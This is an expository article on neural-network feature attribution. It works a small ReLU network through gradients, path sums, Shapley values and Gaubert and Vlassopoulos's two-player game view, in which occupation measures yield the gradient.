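# Explaining a neural network's output as a game: occupation measures, Shapley values and integrated gradients

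## What an attribution claims, and the small network used as the example

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. Each method takes the model and one input and returns one number per input variable, measuring how much that variable contributed to the output. Some methods use calculus and others use game theory. Recent work uses a branch of game theory that attribution had not used before. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2025) proved in *ReLU and Softplus Neural Nets as Zero-Sum Turn-Based Games* that the output of a common type of neural network equals the value of a game between two opponents. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), by Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, then showed how to obtain attributions from how those opponents play.

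Attributions have practical uses beyond inspection. A model that detects skin cancer may have learned to rely on an artefact in the photographs that is unrelated to the disease. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure for finding such artefacts, locating them in the image, correcting the model and testing it again, and applies it to melanoma detection and bone-age estimation. With language models, researchers often want to know which internal component was responsible for an output. *Playing the Network Backward* cites studies that used attributions to identify individual attention heads, the components that move information between words, and to locate the parts of larger circuits. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) scores a model's parameters and uses the scores to guide further training. A faulty attribution can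 mislead a reader, and when it is used to correct or retrain a model, the fault may carry over into that model.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) defines a feature attribution method as any mapping from an input and a model to one number per input variable. This definition includes even a method that always returns zeros. Judging one attribution better than another therefore takes further requirements, and researchers do not agree on which ones to impose.

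An attribution also describes the model, and only indirectly the world. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish it from a causal effect, which would require assumptions about how the data were generated. If a model predicts income from census records and marriage receives a large positive attribution, it does not follow that marrying raises anyone's income.

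### The example network

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron therefore works like a gate that is open when the sum is positive and closed otherwise.

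The following network has two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one output neuron, which makes it small enough to work by hand:

- h1 = ReLU(3·x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2)
- f = ReLU(2·h1 − h2)

The weights into h1 are 3 and −1. Those into h2 are both 1, and h2 is the only neuron with a bias, −2. Computing the output from the input, layer by layer, is the forward pass. At x = (2, 2) it runs:

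- h1 = ReLU(3·2 − 2) = ReLU(4) = 4
- h2 = ReLU(2 + 2 − 2) = ReLU(2) = 2
- f = ReLU(2·4 − 2) = ReLU(6) = 6

All three gates are open and the output is 6. How much of the 6 belongs to x1, and how much to x2?

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) sets out the standard answer for a linear function, in which each input's contribution is its coefficient times its change from a baseline, the reference input used for comparison. The example network is linear while its gates stay open, and substituting h1 and h2 into the last line gives f = 5·x1 − 3·x2 + 2. With (0, 0) as the baseline, x1 would receive 5·2 = 10 and x2 would receive −3·2 = −6. These contributions add up to 4, but the output rises by 6, from 0 at the baseline, where every gate is closed, to 6 at (2, 2). The totals differ because the ReLUs make the network only piecewise linear, and the baseline lies outside the region around (2,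 2) where this formula holds.

### Three meanings of importance

Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement between methods to mathematical choices that users rarely see, and they think the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. The example largely supports them, because "how important is x1?" can mean at least three things.

An attribution can describe how a small change in each input would affect the output. Raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 raises the output from 6 to 6.5, a rate of 5 per unit. Raising x2 by the same amount lowers the output from 6 to 5.7, a rate of −3. The gradient is the list of these rates, here (5, −3). These rates are exact as long as no gate switches.

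Removing an input can change the output by a different amount than the gradient predicts. Replacing x1 with 0 lowers the output from 6 to 0. Extending the gradient that far would predict a drop of 10, to −4, but a ReLU can't output a negative number. The output reaches 0 when x1 falls to 0.8 and stays there as x1 falls further. Replacing x2 with 0 doubles the output to 12, as the gradient predicts, because no gate closes before x2 reaches 0. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) reports a similar experiment on language models, comparing what a model's components compute from the full context with what they compute without the most relevant sentence.

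A network usually has no setting for "absent", so we have to choose a stand-in. Acharya and de Raaij (2026), in *Feature Attribution*, lecture notes for a Harvard course, give three options: a fixed baseline value, a random entry from the dataset, or an entry from the rows that match the inputs still present. Each gives slightly different results. Removing inputs one at a time also does not divide up the output. In the example, it attributes 6 to x1 and −6 to x2, which sum to 0 instead of 6. Dividing the 6 requires completeness, the property that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

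It is also possible to ask along which routes the network computed its output. With all gates open, the amount that arrives by a route is the starting number multiplied by every weight on the way:

| Route | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| x1 through h1 | 2 · 3 · 2 | 12 |
| x1 through h2 | 2 · 1 · (−1) | −2 |
| x2 through h1 | 2 · (−1) · 2 | −4 |
| x2 through h2 | 2 · 1 · (−1) | −2 |
| bias of h2 | (−2) · (−1) | 2 |

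The amounts sum to 6, and the 2 left over in the linear reading comes from the bias of h2. The table also shows that x1 supports the output through h1 and opposes it through h2. Neither the gradient nor a removal can reveal this opposition, and a single total of 10 hides it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods based on routes through the network. It treats the output as a quantity called relevance and passes it back one layer at a time. Its counterpart to completeness is conservation, which means that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Because LRP produces scores at every layer, it can also be used to study a model's interior. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) uses a version for language models to estimate how many layers deep a word's information still takes part in finding an answer.

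### Players who share and players who oppose

Game theory enters attribution in two different ways. The economist Alvin Roth explains in *Lloyd Shapley* (2016), his obituary of the mathematician, that game theorists once treated cooperative and non-cooperative games as fairly distinct. Cooperative models concern what groups of players could achieve if they agreed, while non-cooperative models concern the strategic choices of individuals.

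A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function, which assigns a worth to every coalition (subset of the players). Acharya and de Raaij use the example of a six-seat parliament in which three parties hold three, two and one of the seats, and a bill needs four votes. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass the bill and 0 if it cannot. The two smaller parties are equally useful despite their different sizes, because either can pass the bill with the largest party but not with the other small party.

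Attribution treats the model's inputs as players, though they make no decisions, and a coalition is worth whatever the model outputs when only those inputs are present. In the example network, where absent inputs are set to 0, x1 alone is worth 12 and x1 and x2 together are worth 6, so x2 lowers the output by 6 when it joins x1. The Shapley value divides the payout among the players by averaging the change each one makes over all the orders in which they could join.

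In a sequential zero-sum game the players do little else. Two opponents, Max and Min, move through a series of states, and whatever Max wins Min loses. A state is a position in the game, including whose turn it is. Consider a game with three states:

- In A it is Max's turn. Max can stop, which ends the game with no payment, or continue, which leads to B or C with equal probability.
- In B it is Min's turn. Min can stop on the same terms or continue to C.
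- In C the game ends and Min pays Max 5.

Continuing also multiplies every later payment by a factor called the discount, which is 4 at A and 3 at B. Discounts in economics are usually below 1, but Gaubert and Vlassopoulos allow larger ones. They rescale a network's weights to turn them into probabilities, and the discount restores the original scale.

A policy is a player's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is one play of the game, such as A, C. We find the best policies by working backwards. C is worth 5 to Max. At B, Min would lose 3·5 = 15 by continuing and nothing by stopping, so Min stops and B is worth 0. At A, continuing is worth 4·(½·0 + ½·5) = 10, so Max continues. These two policies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better from any state by changing only their own policy. For example, Max would receive 0 instead of 10 by stopping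 at A, and Min's expected loss would rise from 10 to 40 if Min continued at B.

The occupation measure of a state is the expected number of visits to it, with each visit weighted by the product of the discounts on the way there. Play reaches C half of the time, and the discount at A is 4, so the occupation measure of C is ½·4 = 2.

| State | Choice at equilibrium | Value to Max | Chance of a visit | Occupation measure |
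|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Max continues | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Min stops | 0 | ½ | 2 |
| C | none, the game ends | 5 | ½ | 2 |

Multiplying the payment at C by the occupation measure of C gives 5·2 = 10, which is the value of the game. The measure depends on the policies. If Min continued at B, the trajectory A, B, C would add ½·4·3 = 6 to the measure of C, raising it to 8. Min avoids the resulting loss of 5·8 = 40 by stopping.

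The occupation measure is therefore a candidate for attribution. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos construct a game of this kind from the neurons of a network, with the network's inputs as the final payments, and *Playing the Network Backward* derives each input's credit from the weighted play that reaches it. *Playing the Network Backward* describes Shapley-value methods as distinct and complementary. They measure contributions relative to a baseline and need only the model's outputs, while the backward game tracks relevance through the interior of the network and needs its weights.

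### One Shapley, two theories

The two kinds of game are easy to confuse because both are associated with Shapley, who published foundational work on each in 1953. Roth recounts that one paper introduced the Shapley value for cooperative games. Another, *Stochastic Games*, described games in which the players' choices determine both the payoffs and the probabilities of moving to the next state. In *Stochastic games* (2015), Solan and Vieille call this the first general dynamic model of a game. In Shapley's version both players choose at the same time, whereas in the turn-based games that represent neural networks only one player has a choice in each state. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos note that the optimal policies in these turn-based games therefore need no randomness.

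The backward calculation from C to B to A is an instance of what the paper calls the Shapley-Bellman recursion, after Shapley's work on stochastic games and Richard Bellman's equation for the one-player case. The paper proves that evaluating a ReLU network from input to output amounts to running this recursion on the corresponding game. The recursion is unrelated to Shapley values, since it involves no coalitions and no averaging over orders of joining. The paper's "Shapley operators" also come from stochastic games. The popular attribution method SHAP, however, is named after the Shapley value from cooperative game theory.

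## Rewriting a ReLU network as a two-player game

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos build the ReLU net game directly from a network's weights and biases. Play starts at the output neuron and moves back one layer at a time, opposite to the forward pass, until it reaches an input or a player stops.

### The rules of play

Each neuron becomes two states, one for Max's turn and one for Min's. For the neuron h1 of the example network, these are h1+ and h1−. Each input also becomes two states, but neither player makes a choice there. When a player stops, play moves to the cemetery state, where it remains forever with no payments.

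A game proceeds as follows:

1. Play starts at the output neuron, with Max to move.
2. The player in turn either stops, which ends the game without further payment, or continues.
3. A player who continues receives the neuron's bias from the opponent. If the bias is negative, the player pays the opponent instead.
4. Chance selects a neuron one layer closer to the inputs. Its probability is the absolute value of the connecting weight, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights into the current neuron.
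5. If the connecting weight is positive, the same player moves next. If it is negative, the turn passes to the opponent.
6. The sum from step 4 is also the discount, which multiplies every later payment.
7. When play reaches an input, the player in turn receives the input's value from the opponent and the game ends. If the value is negative, the player pays.

These rules split each weight into a size and a sign. The weight from x2 into h1 is −1, and the absolute weights into h1 add up to 4. Play therefore moves from h1 to x2 with probability 1/4, the discount is 4, and the turn passes to the other player. Multiplying the probability by the discount gives the size of the weight, 1. Passing the turn gives the minus sign, because the game is zero-sum. If the turn passes twice on the way to an input, the two sign changes cancel, just as two negative numbers multiply to a positive.

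The discounts in the example are 3 at the output, 4 at h1 and 2 at h2. Discounts this large are acceptable here because the number of layers limits the number of moves. In a game that could go on forever, the payments might add up to infinity. MIT's lecture notes *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) allow a discount of exactly 1 in games with a fixed number of steps, because a finite sum cannot diverge. The same reasoning covers discounts above 1. Every discount must be positive because step 4 divides by it, so each neuron needs at least one nonzero incoming weight.

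The discounts also limit how sensitive the network can be. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos prove that if no input changes by more than some amount, the output changes by at most that amount times the product of each layer's largest discount. For the example network the product is 3·4 = 12, so changing each input by at most 0.1 changes the output by at most 1.2. The largest possible change is actually 0.8, which happens around (2, 2) when x1 rises and x2 falls.

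### Why the value equals the output

The value of a state is the amount Max can expect from that state onward when both players play as well as possible. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* as the point where the most the maximising player can guarantee equals the least the minimising player can hold the result to. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos's central theorem is that each neuron's output is the value of its Max state, and the negative of that output is the value of its Min state.

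Let yᵢ be the output of neuron i, bᵢ its bias and wᵢⱼ the weight from an earlier neuron j to neuron i. The weighted input to neuron i is zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·yⱼ + bᵢ, so yᵢ = max(zᵢ, 0). The discount of neuron i is γᵢ = Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ|.

The claim holds at the inputs by construction, because the final payment to Max is xⱼ if it is Max's turn and −xⱼ if it is Min's. Now suppose that it holds for every neuron in one layer, and consider neuron i in the next layer towards the output. If Max continues there, the expected payment is:

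bᵢ + γᵢ · Σⱼ (|wᵢⱼ| / γᵢ) · (value of the next state)

The discount cancels the denominator of the probabilities. If wᵢⱼ is positive, Max keeps the turn, the next state is worth yⱼ, and the term is wᵢⱼ·yⱼ. If wᵢⱼ is negative, Min gets the turn, the next state is worth −yⱼ, and the term is |wᵢⱼ|·(−yⱼ), which also equals wᵢⱼ·yⱼ. Continuing is therefore worth zᵢ. Stopping is worth 0, and Max chooses the larger value, max(zᵢ, 0) = yᵢ.

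At the corresponding Min state, every payment changes sign, so continuing is worth −zᵢ to Max and stopping is worth 0. Min chooses the smaller value, which is −yᵢ. Repeating this step layer by layer extends the claim to the output neuron. The ReLU corresponds to the option to stop, so the argument still works for an output neuron without a ReLU if Max has to continue on the first move.

The proof also shows that the optimal policy for both players is to continue where the gate is open and stop where it is closed. Either choice is optimal when the weighted input is zero. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos state Min's rule as the reverse of Max's, but this conflicts with their recursion, in which Min gains zᵢ by continuing when zᵢ is positive. *Playing the Network Backward* proves that both players follow the same rule in its adapted version of the game.

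### Playing the example network

The example network has ten states besides the cemetery state, since it has three neurons and two inputs. Play from f+, the output with Max to move, can reach only five of the others. Max makes decisions at f+ and h1+, and Min makes one at h2−. At x = (2, 2) the values are as follows:

| State | Discount | Possible next states | Value of continuing, to Max |
|---|---|---|---|
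| h1+ | 4 | x1+ (3/4), x2− (1/4) | 4·(3/4·2 + 1/4·(−2)) = 4 |
| h2− | 2 | x1− (1/2), x2− (1/2) | 2 + 2·(1/2·(−2) + 1/2·(−2)) = −2 |
| f+ | 3 | h1+ (2/3), h2− (1/3) | 3·(2/3·4 + 1/3·(−2)) = 6 |

Min's decision shows how a bias works. The bias of h2 is −2, so Min must pay Max 2 to continue. Min then collects 2 from Max at whichever input comes next, and the discount doubles this to 4. The net gain is 2, so Min continues. If Min stopped at h2− instead, Max could expect 3·(2/3·4) = 8 from the start of the game rather than 6.

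With both players continuing everywhere, four trajectories lead from the output to an input:

| Trajectory | Probability | Total discount | Final payment to Max | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f+, h1+, x1+ | 2/3 · 3/4 = 1/2 | 3 · 4 = 12 | 2 | 12 |
| f+, h1+, x2− | 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/6 | 3 · 4 = 12 | −2 | −4 |
| f+, h2−, x1− | 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6 | 3 · 2 = 6 | −2 | −2 |
| f+, h2−, x2− | 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6 | 3 · 2 = 6 | −2 | −2 |

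Play passes through h2− with probability 1/3, and the only discount applied by then is the factor of 3 from the output, so the bias payment adds 1/3·3·2 = 2. The total is 12 − 4 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 6, which is the network's output. These five amounts match those found earlier by multiplying the weights along each route.

The last three trajectories are equally likely and end with the same payment, yet one contributes twice as much as each of the others because its discounts are larger.

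### Linear regions as fixed policies

At x = (1, 0) the output is also 6, but only the trajectory through h1 to x1 contributes, giving 1/2·12·1 = 6. The neuron h1 now gives 3, while the weighted input of h2 is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, so the gate of h2 is closed. At h2−, Min would still lose 2 by continuing and could expect to gain only 1 afterwards, so Min stops.

Once both policies are fixed, the rest of the game is random, and the expected payment is a linear function of the inputs plus a constant. If both players always continue, it is 5·x1 − 3·x2 + 2. If Min stops at h2− and Max continues everywhere, it is 6·x1 − 2·x2. The network is therefore linear in any region where the optimal policies stay fixed.

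In the example, several policies can share one formula, although Gaubert and Vlassopoulos say that the linear pieces correspond exactly to optimal policies. Depending on the input, the three gates can form five combinations of open and closed, but the network has only three formulas, the two above and a constant 0. For instance, if Max stops at the output, the players' choices at h1 and h2 don't affect the result. The policies therefore give more information than the formula, because they also include what happens at neurons whose changes don't currently affect the output.

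### The output as a sum over routes

The calculation for the example works for any ReLU network. The output is the sum, over all trajectories under the optimal policies, of the probability of each trajectory multiplied by its discounted payments. Since each probability times its discount is the absolute value of a weight, and the changes of turn restore the signs, the sum simplifies to:

f(x) = Σ w(P)·x(P) + Σ w(Q)·b(Q)

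In the first sum, P runs over every route with all gates open from the output to an input. w(P) is the product of the weights on the route, and x(P) is the input at its end. In the second sum, Q runs over routes that end at a neuron's bias, again with all gates open, including that neuron's own. At the end of a route, it is Max's turn if the route contains an even number of negative weights and Min's turn if the number is odd.

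*Playing the Network Backward* describes the first sum as the standard way of writing a ReLU network in terms of its active paths. The game adds a probabilistic interpretation. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos compare the formula to path integrals in physics, which express a quantity as a weighted sum over all the routes a particle might take. In their version, the particle moves backward through the network at random and stops at the first closed gate it reaches.

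This is an impractical way to compute the output of a large network. A network with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 100⁴, or 100 million, routes from the output to an input, but only 30,100 weights. Working backwards through the values visits each weight once. Using the formula also requires knowing which gates are open, which takes a forward pass that already produces the output. The formula is still useful for analysing a computation after it has taken place.

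### Networks with only positive weights

The turn passes only at negative weights. If a network has none, Max moves throughout and the game reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker facing random outcomes. Biases may still be negative, so Max may have to decide whether accepting one is worthwhile. Kiefer and colleagues note that these processes are also called "games against nature", since the second player is passive.

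This limits the functions that such networks can compute. Each of Max's policies gives a linear function of the inputs plus a constant, and the output is the largest of these, so its graph can bend upwards but never downwards. Raising an input can also never lower the output, because all the weights are positive. Neither restriction holds for the example network, whose output falls when x2 rises from 2. Min represents the parts of a network that subtract.

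### Smooth networks and an entropy bonus

A ReLU gate switches abruptly at zero. Some networks use a smoother function instead, called Softplus:

Softplus(z) = τ·log(1 + e^(z/τ))

The positive number τ, the temperature, controls the smoothness. As τ approaches 0, Softplus approaches ReLU.

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos obtain Softplus networks by changing one thing about the game. Players may now choose at random between stopping and continuing, and they receive a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is τ times the entropy of the choice, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one option is certain and largest when both are equally likely. If Max continues with probability p at a neuron whose weighted input is z, the expected payment including the bonus is:

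p·z + τ·(−p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p))

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best choice, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z/τ)). Substituting this into the expression gives τ·log(1 + e^(z/τ)), the Softplus function. Min receives the same bonus, which reduces Max's winnings, so the value at a Min state is again the negative of the neuron's output. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

With τ = 1 in the example, Max continues at h1+ with probability 0.98, Min continues at h2− with probability 0.88, and Max continues at f+ with probability 0.997. The output is 5.91 instead of 6. With τ = 0.1, the output differs from 6 by less than a billionth.

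In the Softplus version, the players always randomise, most of all when the weighted input is close to zero. Chance still selects the next neuron according to the weights. Letting the players choose the route as well requires a different game, the Routing Game.

### Bounds, certificates and training

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos use the game to bound a network's output over a range of inputs. Their method relies on every transition probability and discount being non-negative, so raising a final payment to Max never lowers the value of the game. For an upper bound, we set each final payment as favourably to Max as the range allows. Max receives the largest possible value of an input reached on Max's turn and pays the smallest possible value of one reached on Min's turn. The opposite settings give a lower bound.

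Suppose x1 and x2 each lie between 1.5 and 2.5 in the example network. For the upper bound, Max's payoff is 2.5 at x1+ and −1.5 at both x1− and x2−. The value of h1+ is then 3·2.5 − 1.5 = 6 and the value of h2− is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the output cannot exceed 2·6 − 1 = 11. The same calculation with the opposite settings gives a lower bound of 1. An application that accepts an input when the output is at least 1 would therefore accept every input in this range.

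The actual outputs run only from 2 to 10. The bounds are too wide because the upper calculation sets x1 to 2.5 on the route through h1 and to 1.5 on the route through h2, although x1 can have only one value at a time. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos show that their method coincides with an existing one from abstract interpretation, a field that proves limits on the variables of computer programs. That method gives each variable a separate range, and they acknowledge that this generally produces coarse results. They leave methods that also track relations between variables to future work.

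A player's policy can serve as a certificate, meaning a proof that the network makes a particular decision for certain inputs. Suppose a classifier accepts an input when the output is at least 4. We fix a policy for Max and let Min respond optimally. The result can never exceed the true output, because Max might have done better with another policy. If the result is at least 4, the network accepts the input.

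In the example, suppose Max continues at both f+ and h1+. Min then chooses between stopping at h2−, which gives 6·x1 − 2·x2, and continuing, which gives 5·x1 − 3·x2 + 2. If both values are at least 4, Min cannot prevent acceptance. At (2, 2) they are 8 and 6. We can use this certificate without knowing whether the gate of h2 is open, and it covers inputs on both sides of that boundary.

The inputs that any fixed policy certifies form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos prove that these polyhedra cover every input the network accepts, and that fixing Min's policy produces certificates of rejection in the same way. They compare Max to a prosecutor trying to establish a property of the input, and Min to the defence trying to establish the opposite. In the example, a single policy covers all accepted inputs because an output of 4 is possible only if the gates of f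 and h1 are both open. A network of 100 neurons could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ policies for Max, so the theorem guarantees that suitable certificates exist but doesn't make them easy to find.

Training a network corresponds to finding the rules of a game from examples. Normally the rules are known and the players look for the game's value. In training, each example pairs an input with a desired output, which correspond to final payments and values in the game. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos call this an inverse game problem, in which the unknowns are the transition probabilities and the payments along the way. The discounts must also be found, because the probabilities alone do not determine the size of the weights.

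None of these uses assigns credit to individual inputs. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that the original work did not connect the game to attribution or to the backward pass, which calculates gradients. However, Vlassopoulos (2026), in *ReLU and Softplus Neural Nets as Zero-Sum, Turn-Based, Stopping Games*, a talk recorded in May 2026, listed the interpretability of classifiers among the consequences of the approach. *Playing the Network Backward* treats the distribution of trajectories as the explanation, while Gaubert and Vlassopoulos used it to calculate the output.

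## Reading the gradient from how often each player visits an input

The example network outputs 6 at both x = (1, 0) and x = (2, 2), so the game of Gaubert and Vlassopoulos has the same value at these points. But at (1, 0) Max collects 6 and Min collects nothing, while at (2, 2) Max collects 14 and Min collects 8. *Playing the Network Backward* adapts the game to track the two totals separately, whereas the original tracks only their difference. The occupation measures of the adapted version, called the Stopping Game, give the gradient.

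### Separate payoffs for Max and Min

The states, moves, probabilities and discounts are the same as before. Only the payments change. In the original game each payment passes from one player to the other, whereas in the Stopping Game both players collect payoffs from outside the game, and no payoff is negative:

- When a player continues at a neuron with a positive bias, that player collects the bias. If the bias is negative, the opponent collects its absolute value.
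- When play reaches a positive input, the player in turn collects its value. If the input is negative, the opponent collects its absolute value.
- When a player stops, neither player collects anything more.

Each player tries to maximise their own total minus the opponent's, so the best choices are the same as in the original game. Players continue where the gate is open and stop where it is closed. These choices are the only equilibrium unless some neuron's weighted input is exactly zero.

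### The Stopping Decomposition

The expected payoffs split the output yᵢ of each neuron into two non-negative parts. The supporting part, yᵢ⁺, is the payoff expected by the player whose turn it is at neuron i, and the opposing part, yᵢ⁻, is the payoff expected by the opponent. *Playing the Network Backward* calls this split the Stopping Decomposition.

Calculating it takes one forward pass. For a weight, bias or input u, let u⁺ = max(u, 0) and u⁻ = max(−u, 0), so that u = u⁺ − u⁻. The two parts of each input are then its starting values, and the weighted input of neuron i splits into:

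zᵢ⁺ = bᵢ⁺ + Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ⁺·yⱼ⁺ + wᵢⱼ⁻·yⱼ⁻)

zᵢ⁻ = bᵢ⁻ + Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ⁺·yⱼ⁻ + wᵢⱼ⁻·yⱼ⁺)

A positive weight passes support on as support and opposition as opposition. A negative weight swaps them, just as it passes the turn in the game. Subtracting the second line from the first gives bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·(yⱼ⁺ − yⱼ⁻), which is the ordinary weighted input zᵢ. The gate then acts on both parts together:

(yᵢ⁺, yᵢ⁻) = (zᵢ⁺, zᵢ⁻) if zᵢ⁺ > zᵢ⁻, and (0, 0) otherwise

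The difference yᵢ⁺ − yᵢ⁻ is therefore always the neuron's output. At (2, 2) the example network gives:

| Neuron | Supporting part | Opposing part | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3·2 + 1·0 = 6 | 3·0 + 1·2 = 2 | 4 |
| h2 | 1·2 + 1·2 = 4 | 2 + 1·0 + 1·0 = 2 | 2 |
| f | 2·6 + 1·2 = 14 | 2·2 + 1·4 = 8 | 6 |

The bias of h2 is −2, so it appears in the opposing part of h2. The weight from h2 to the output is negative, which turns this 2 into support for f.

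The same numbers can be read as sums over routes. As before, w(P) is the product of the weights on an open route P, and x(P) is the input at its end. Leaving out the biases, the two parts of the output are:

f⁺ = Σ |w(P)|·x(P)⁺ over routes with an even number of negative weights + Σ |w(P)|·x(P)⁻ over routes with an odd number

f⁻ = Σ |w(P)|·x(P)⁻ over routes with an even number of negative weights + Σ |w(P)|·x(P)⁺ over routes with an odd number

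A route that ends at a positive input or bias favours Max if it has an even number of negative weights and Min if it has an odd number. A negative input or bias reverses this. In effect, the decomposition adds up the positive and negative route amounts separately. At (2, 2), the positive amounts are 12 from x1 through h1 and 2 from the bias, which give a total of 14 for Max. The negative amounts are −4, −2 and −2, which give a total of 8 for Min.

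### From visits to the gradient

The occupation measure has so far been a weighted count of visits. Formally, let ζ₀, ζ₁, ζ₂ and so on be the successive states of a trajectory, and let dₜ be the product of the discounts at all states before step t, with d₀ = 1. The discounted occupation measure of a state v is:

Γ(v) = E[Σₜ dₜ·1{ζₜ = v}]

The expression 1{ζₜ = v} equals 1 if play is in state v at step t and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all trajectories under the equilibrium policies. In the example at (2, 2) both players always continue, so the measures are:

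| State | Probability of a visit times discounts | Occupation measure |
|---|---|---|
| f+ | 1 · 1 | 1 |
| h1+ | 2/3 · 3 | 2 |
| h2− | 1/3 · 3 | 1 |
| x1+ | 1/2 · 12 | 6 |
| x1− | 1/6 · 6 | 1 |
| x2+ | never reached | 0 |
| x2− | 1/6 · 12 + 1/6 · 6 | 3 |

The central theorem of *Playing the Network Backward* for this game is that the gradient at an input is the measure of its Max state minus the measure of its Min state:

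∂f/∂xₖ = Γ(xₖ+) − Γ(xₖ−)

For the example this gives 6 − 1 = 5 at x1 and 0 − 3 = −3 at x2.

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, gives the same result. It starts with 1 at the output and multiplies by the weights on the way back, so h1 receives 2 and h2 receives −1. Then x1 receives 2·3 + (−1)·1 = 5, and x2 receives 2·(−1) + (−1)·1 = −3.

The proof rests on what happens in a single step. Let Γ(v | s) be the measure of v when play starts from state s, and suppose that play starts at neuron i with Max to move. If the gate is closed, Max stops and the measure of every earlier state is 0. If the gate is open, the discount cancels the denominator of the transition probabilities, as it did in the proof for the value of the game. With gᵢ = 1 for an open gate and gᵢ = 0 for a closed one, this gives:

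Γ(v | i+) = gᵢ·Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ⁺·Γ(v | j+) + wᵢⱼ⁻·Γ(v | j−))

Now let D(i) = Γ(xₖ+ | i+) − Γ(xₖ− | i+). Both players follow the same rule, so starting on Min's turn instead of Max's only exchanges the two measures, and the difference becomes −D(i). Applying the recursion to xₖ+ and xₖ− and subtracting gives:

D(i) = gᵢ·Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ⁺ − wᵢⱼ⁻)·D(j) = gᵢ·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·D(j)

This is the chain rule for the derivative of yᵢ with respect to xₖ. D and the derivative also have the same starting values, 1 at xₖ and 0 at every other input, so they are equal at every neuron, including the output.

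The theorem also holds for neurons inside the network. The occupation measures of h1 are 2 for Max and 0 for Min, and those of h2 are 0 for Max and 1 for Min. Subtracting Min's measure from Max's gives 2 for h1 and −1 for h2, the same values found by backpropagation.

### What the two measures add

Backpropagation already gives the gradient, and it needs only one number per neuron where the game needs two. The theorem is useful because it keeps the two measures separate, while the gradient is only their difference. An input with measures of 50 and 50 has a gradient of 0, and so does an input that no open route reaches. A small change in either one doesn't change the output, but the network uses the first heavily on both sides and doesn't use the second at all.

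Each measure can also be interpreted separately, because *Playing the Network Backward* proves that it is the derivative of one part of the Stopping Decomposition. Raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 raises Max's expected payoff by 0.6 and Min's by 0.1, so the output rises by 0.5. Raising x2 by the same amount leaves Max's payoff unchanged and raises Min's by 0.3, so the output falls by 0.3. The positive gradient at x1 therefore combines two opposing effects, while the negative gradient at x2 comes only from the change in Min's payoff.

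This extra detail has drawbacks. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient wherever it exists, but their separate measures can differ. The measures can also become much larger than the gradient in a deep network, because they add up the absolute values of route weights, so positive and negative weights don't cancel.

### Skip connections, max pooling and ties

Many image classifiers contain operations other than weighted sums and ReLUs, such as skip connections. A skip connection carries a value past one or more layers and adds it to those layers' output. In the Stopping Game, play moves from this sum to one of the two summands at random, each with probability 1/2. The same player keeps the turn, and the discount is 2. Since 1/2·2 = 1, each summand contributes its full value.

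Suppose a skip connection adds x2 to the output of the example network, which raises the output from 6 to 8. Play now begins at the addition, and half the trajectories go straight to x2+. This adds 1/2·2 = 1 to the measure of x2+ and leaves the other input measures unchanged. The gradient at x2 becomes 1 − 3 = −2, which is correct.

The even split is a convention. Play could instead take the two branches with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, as long as the discounts were 4 and 4/3. The payoffs and occupation measures would be the same, but trajectories would take each branch with a different frequency, which matters for any method that compares trajectory distributions. *Playing the Network Backward* justifies the even split as the choice that avoids assuming either summand is more responsible.

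Max pooling keeps the largest of a group of values. In the game, the player whose turn it is chooses which of these values to move to, with no payment and a discount of 1. Both players prefer the largest value, because a neuron's output is worth the same to whichever player has the turn there. The largest value therefore receives the whole measure and the others receive none, which matches the gradient. The proof assumes that the pooled values are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU.

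The players need a rule for ties. At x = (1.5, 0.5) the weighted input of h2 is exactly 0, so Min does equally well by stopping or continuing. The measures give the gradient (6, −2) if Min stops and (5, −3) if Min continues. These are the slopes on the two sides of the boundary. The output here is 8 and has no single gradient. *Playing the Network Backward* states its theorem for players who stop at ties and who choose the first of several equal values in max pooling. In its software, players continue when a weighted input is exactly zero, which changes nothing at other points.

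### Smooth gates and manipulated explanations

The jump from (6, −2) to (5, −3) shows a weakness of gradients as explanations. Two almost identical inputs can lie on opposite sides of a gate and receive different explanations, and a large network has many gates for an attacker to exploit. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes earlier work that turned explanations into arbitrary target images by making imperceptible changes to the input.

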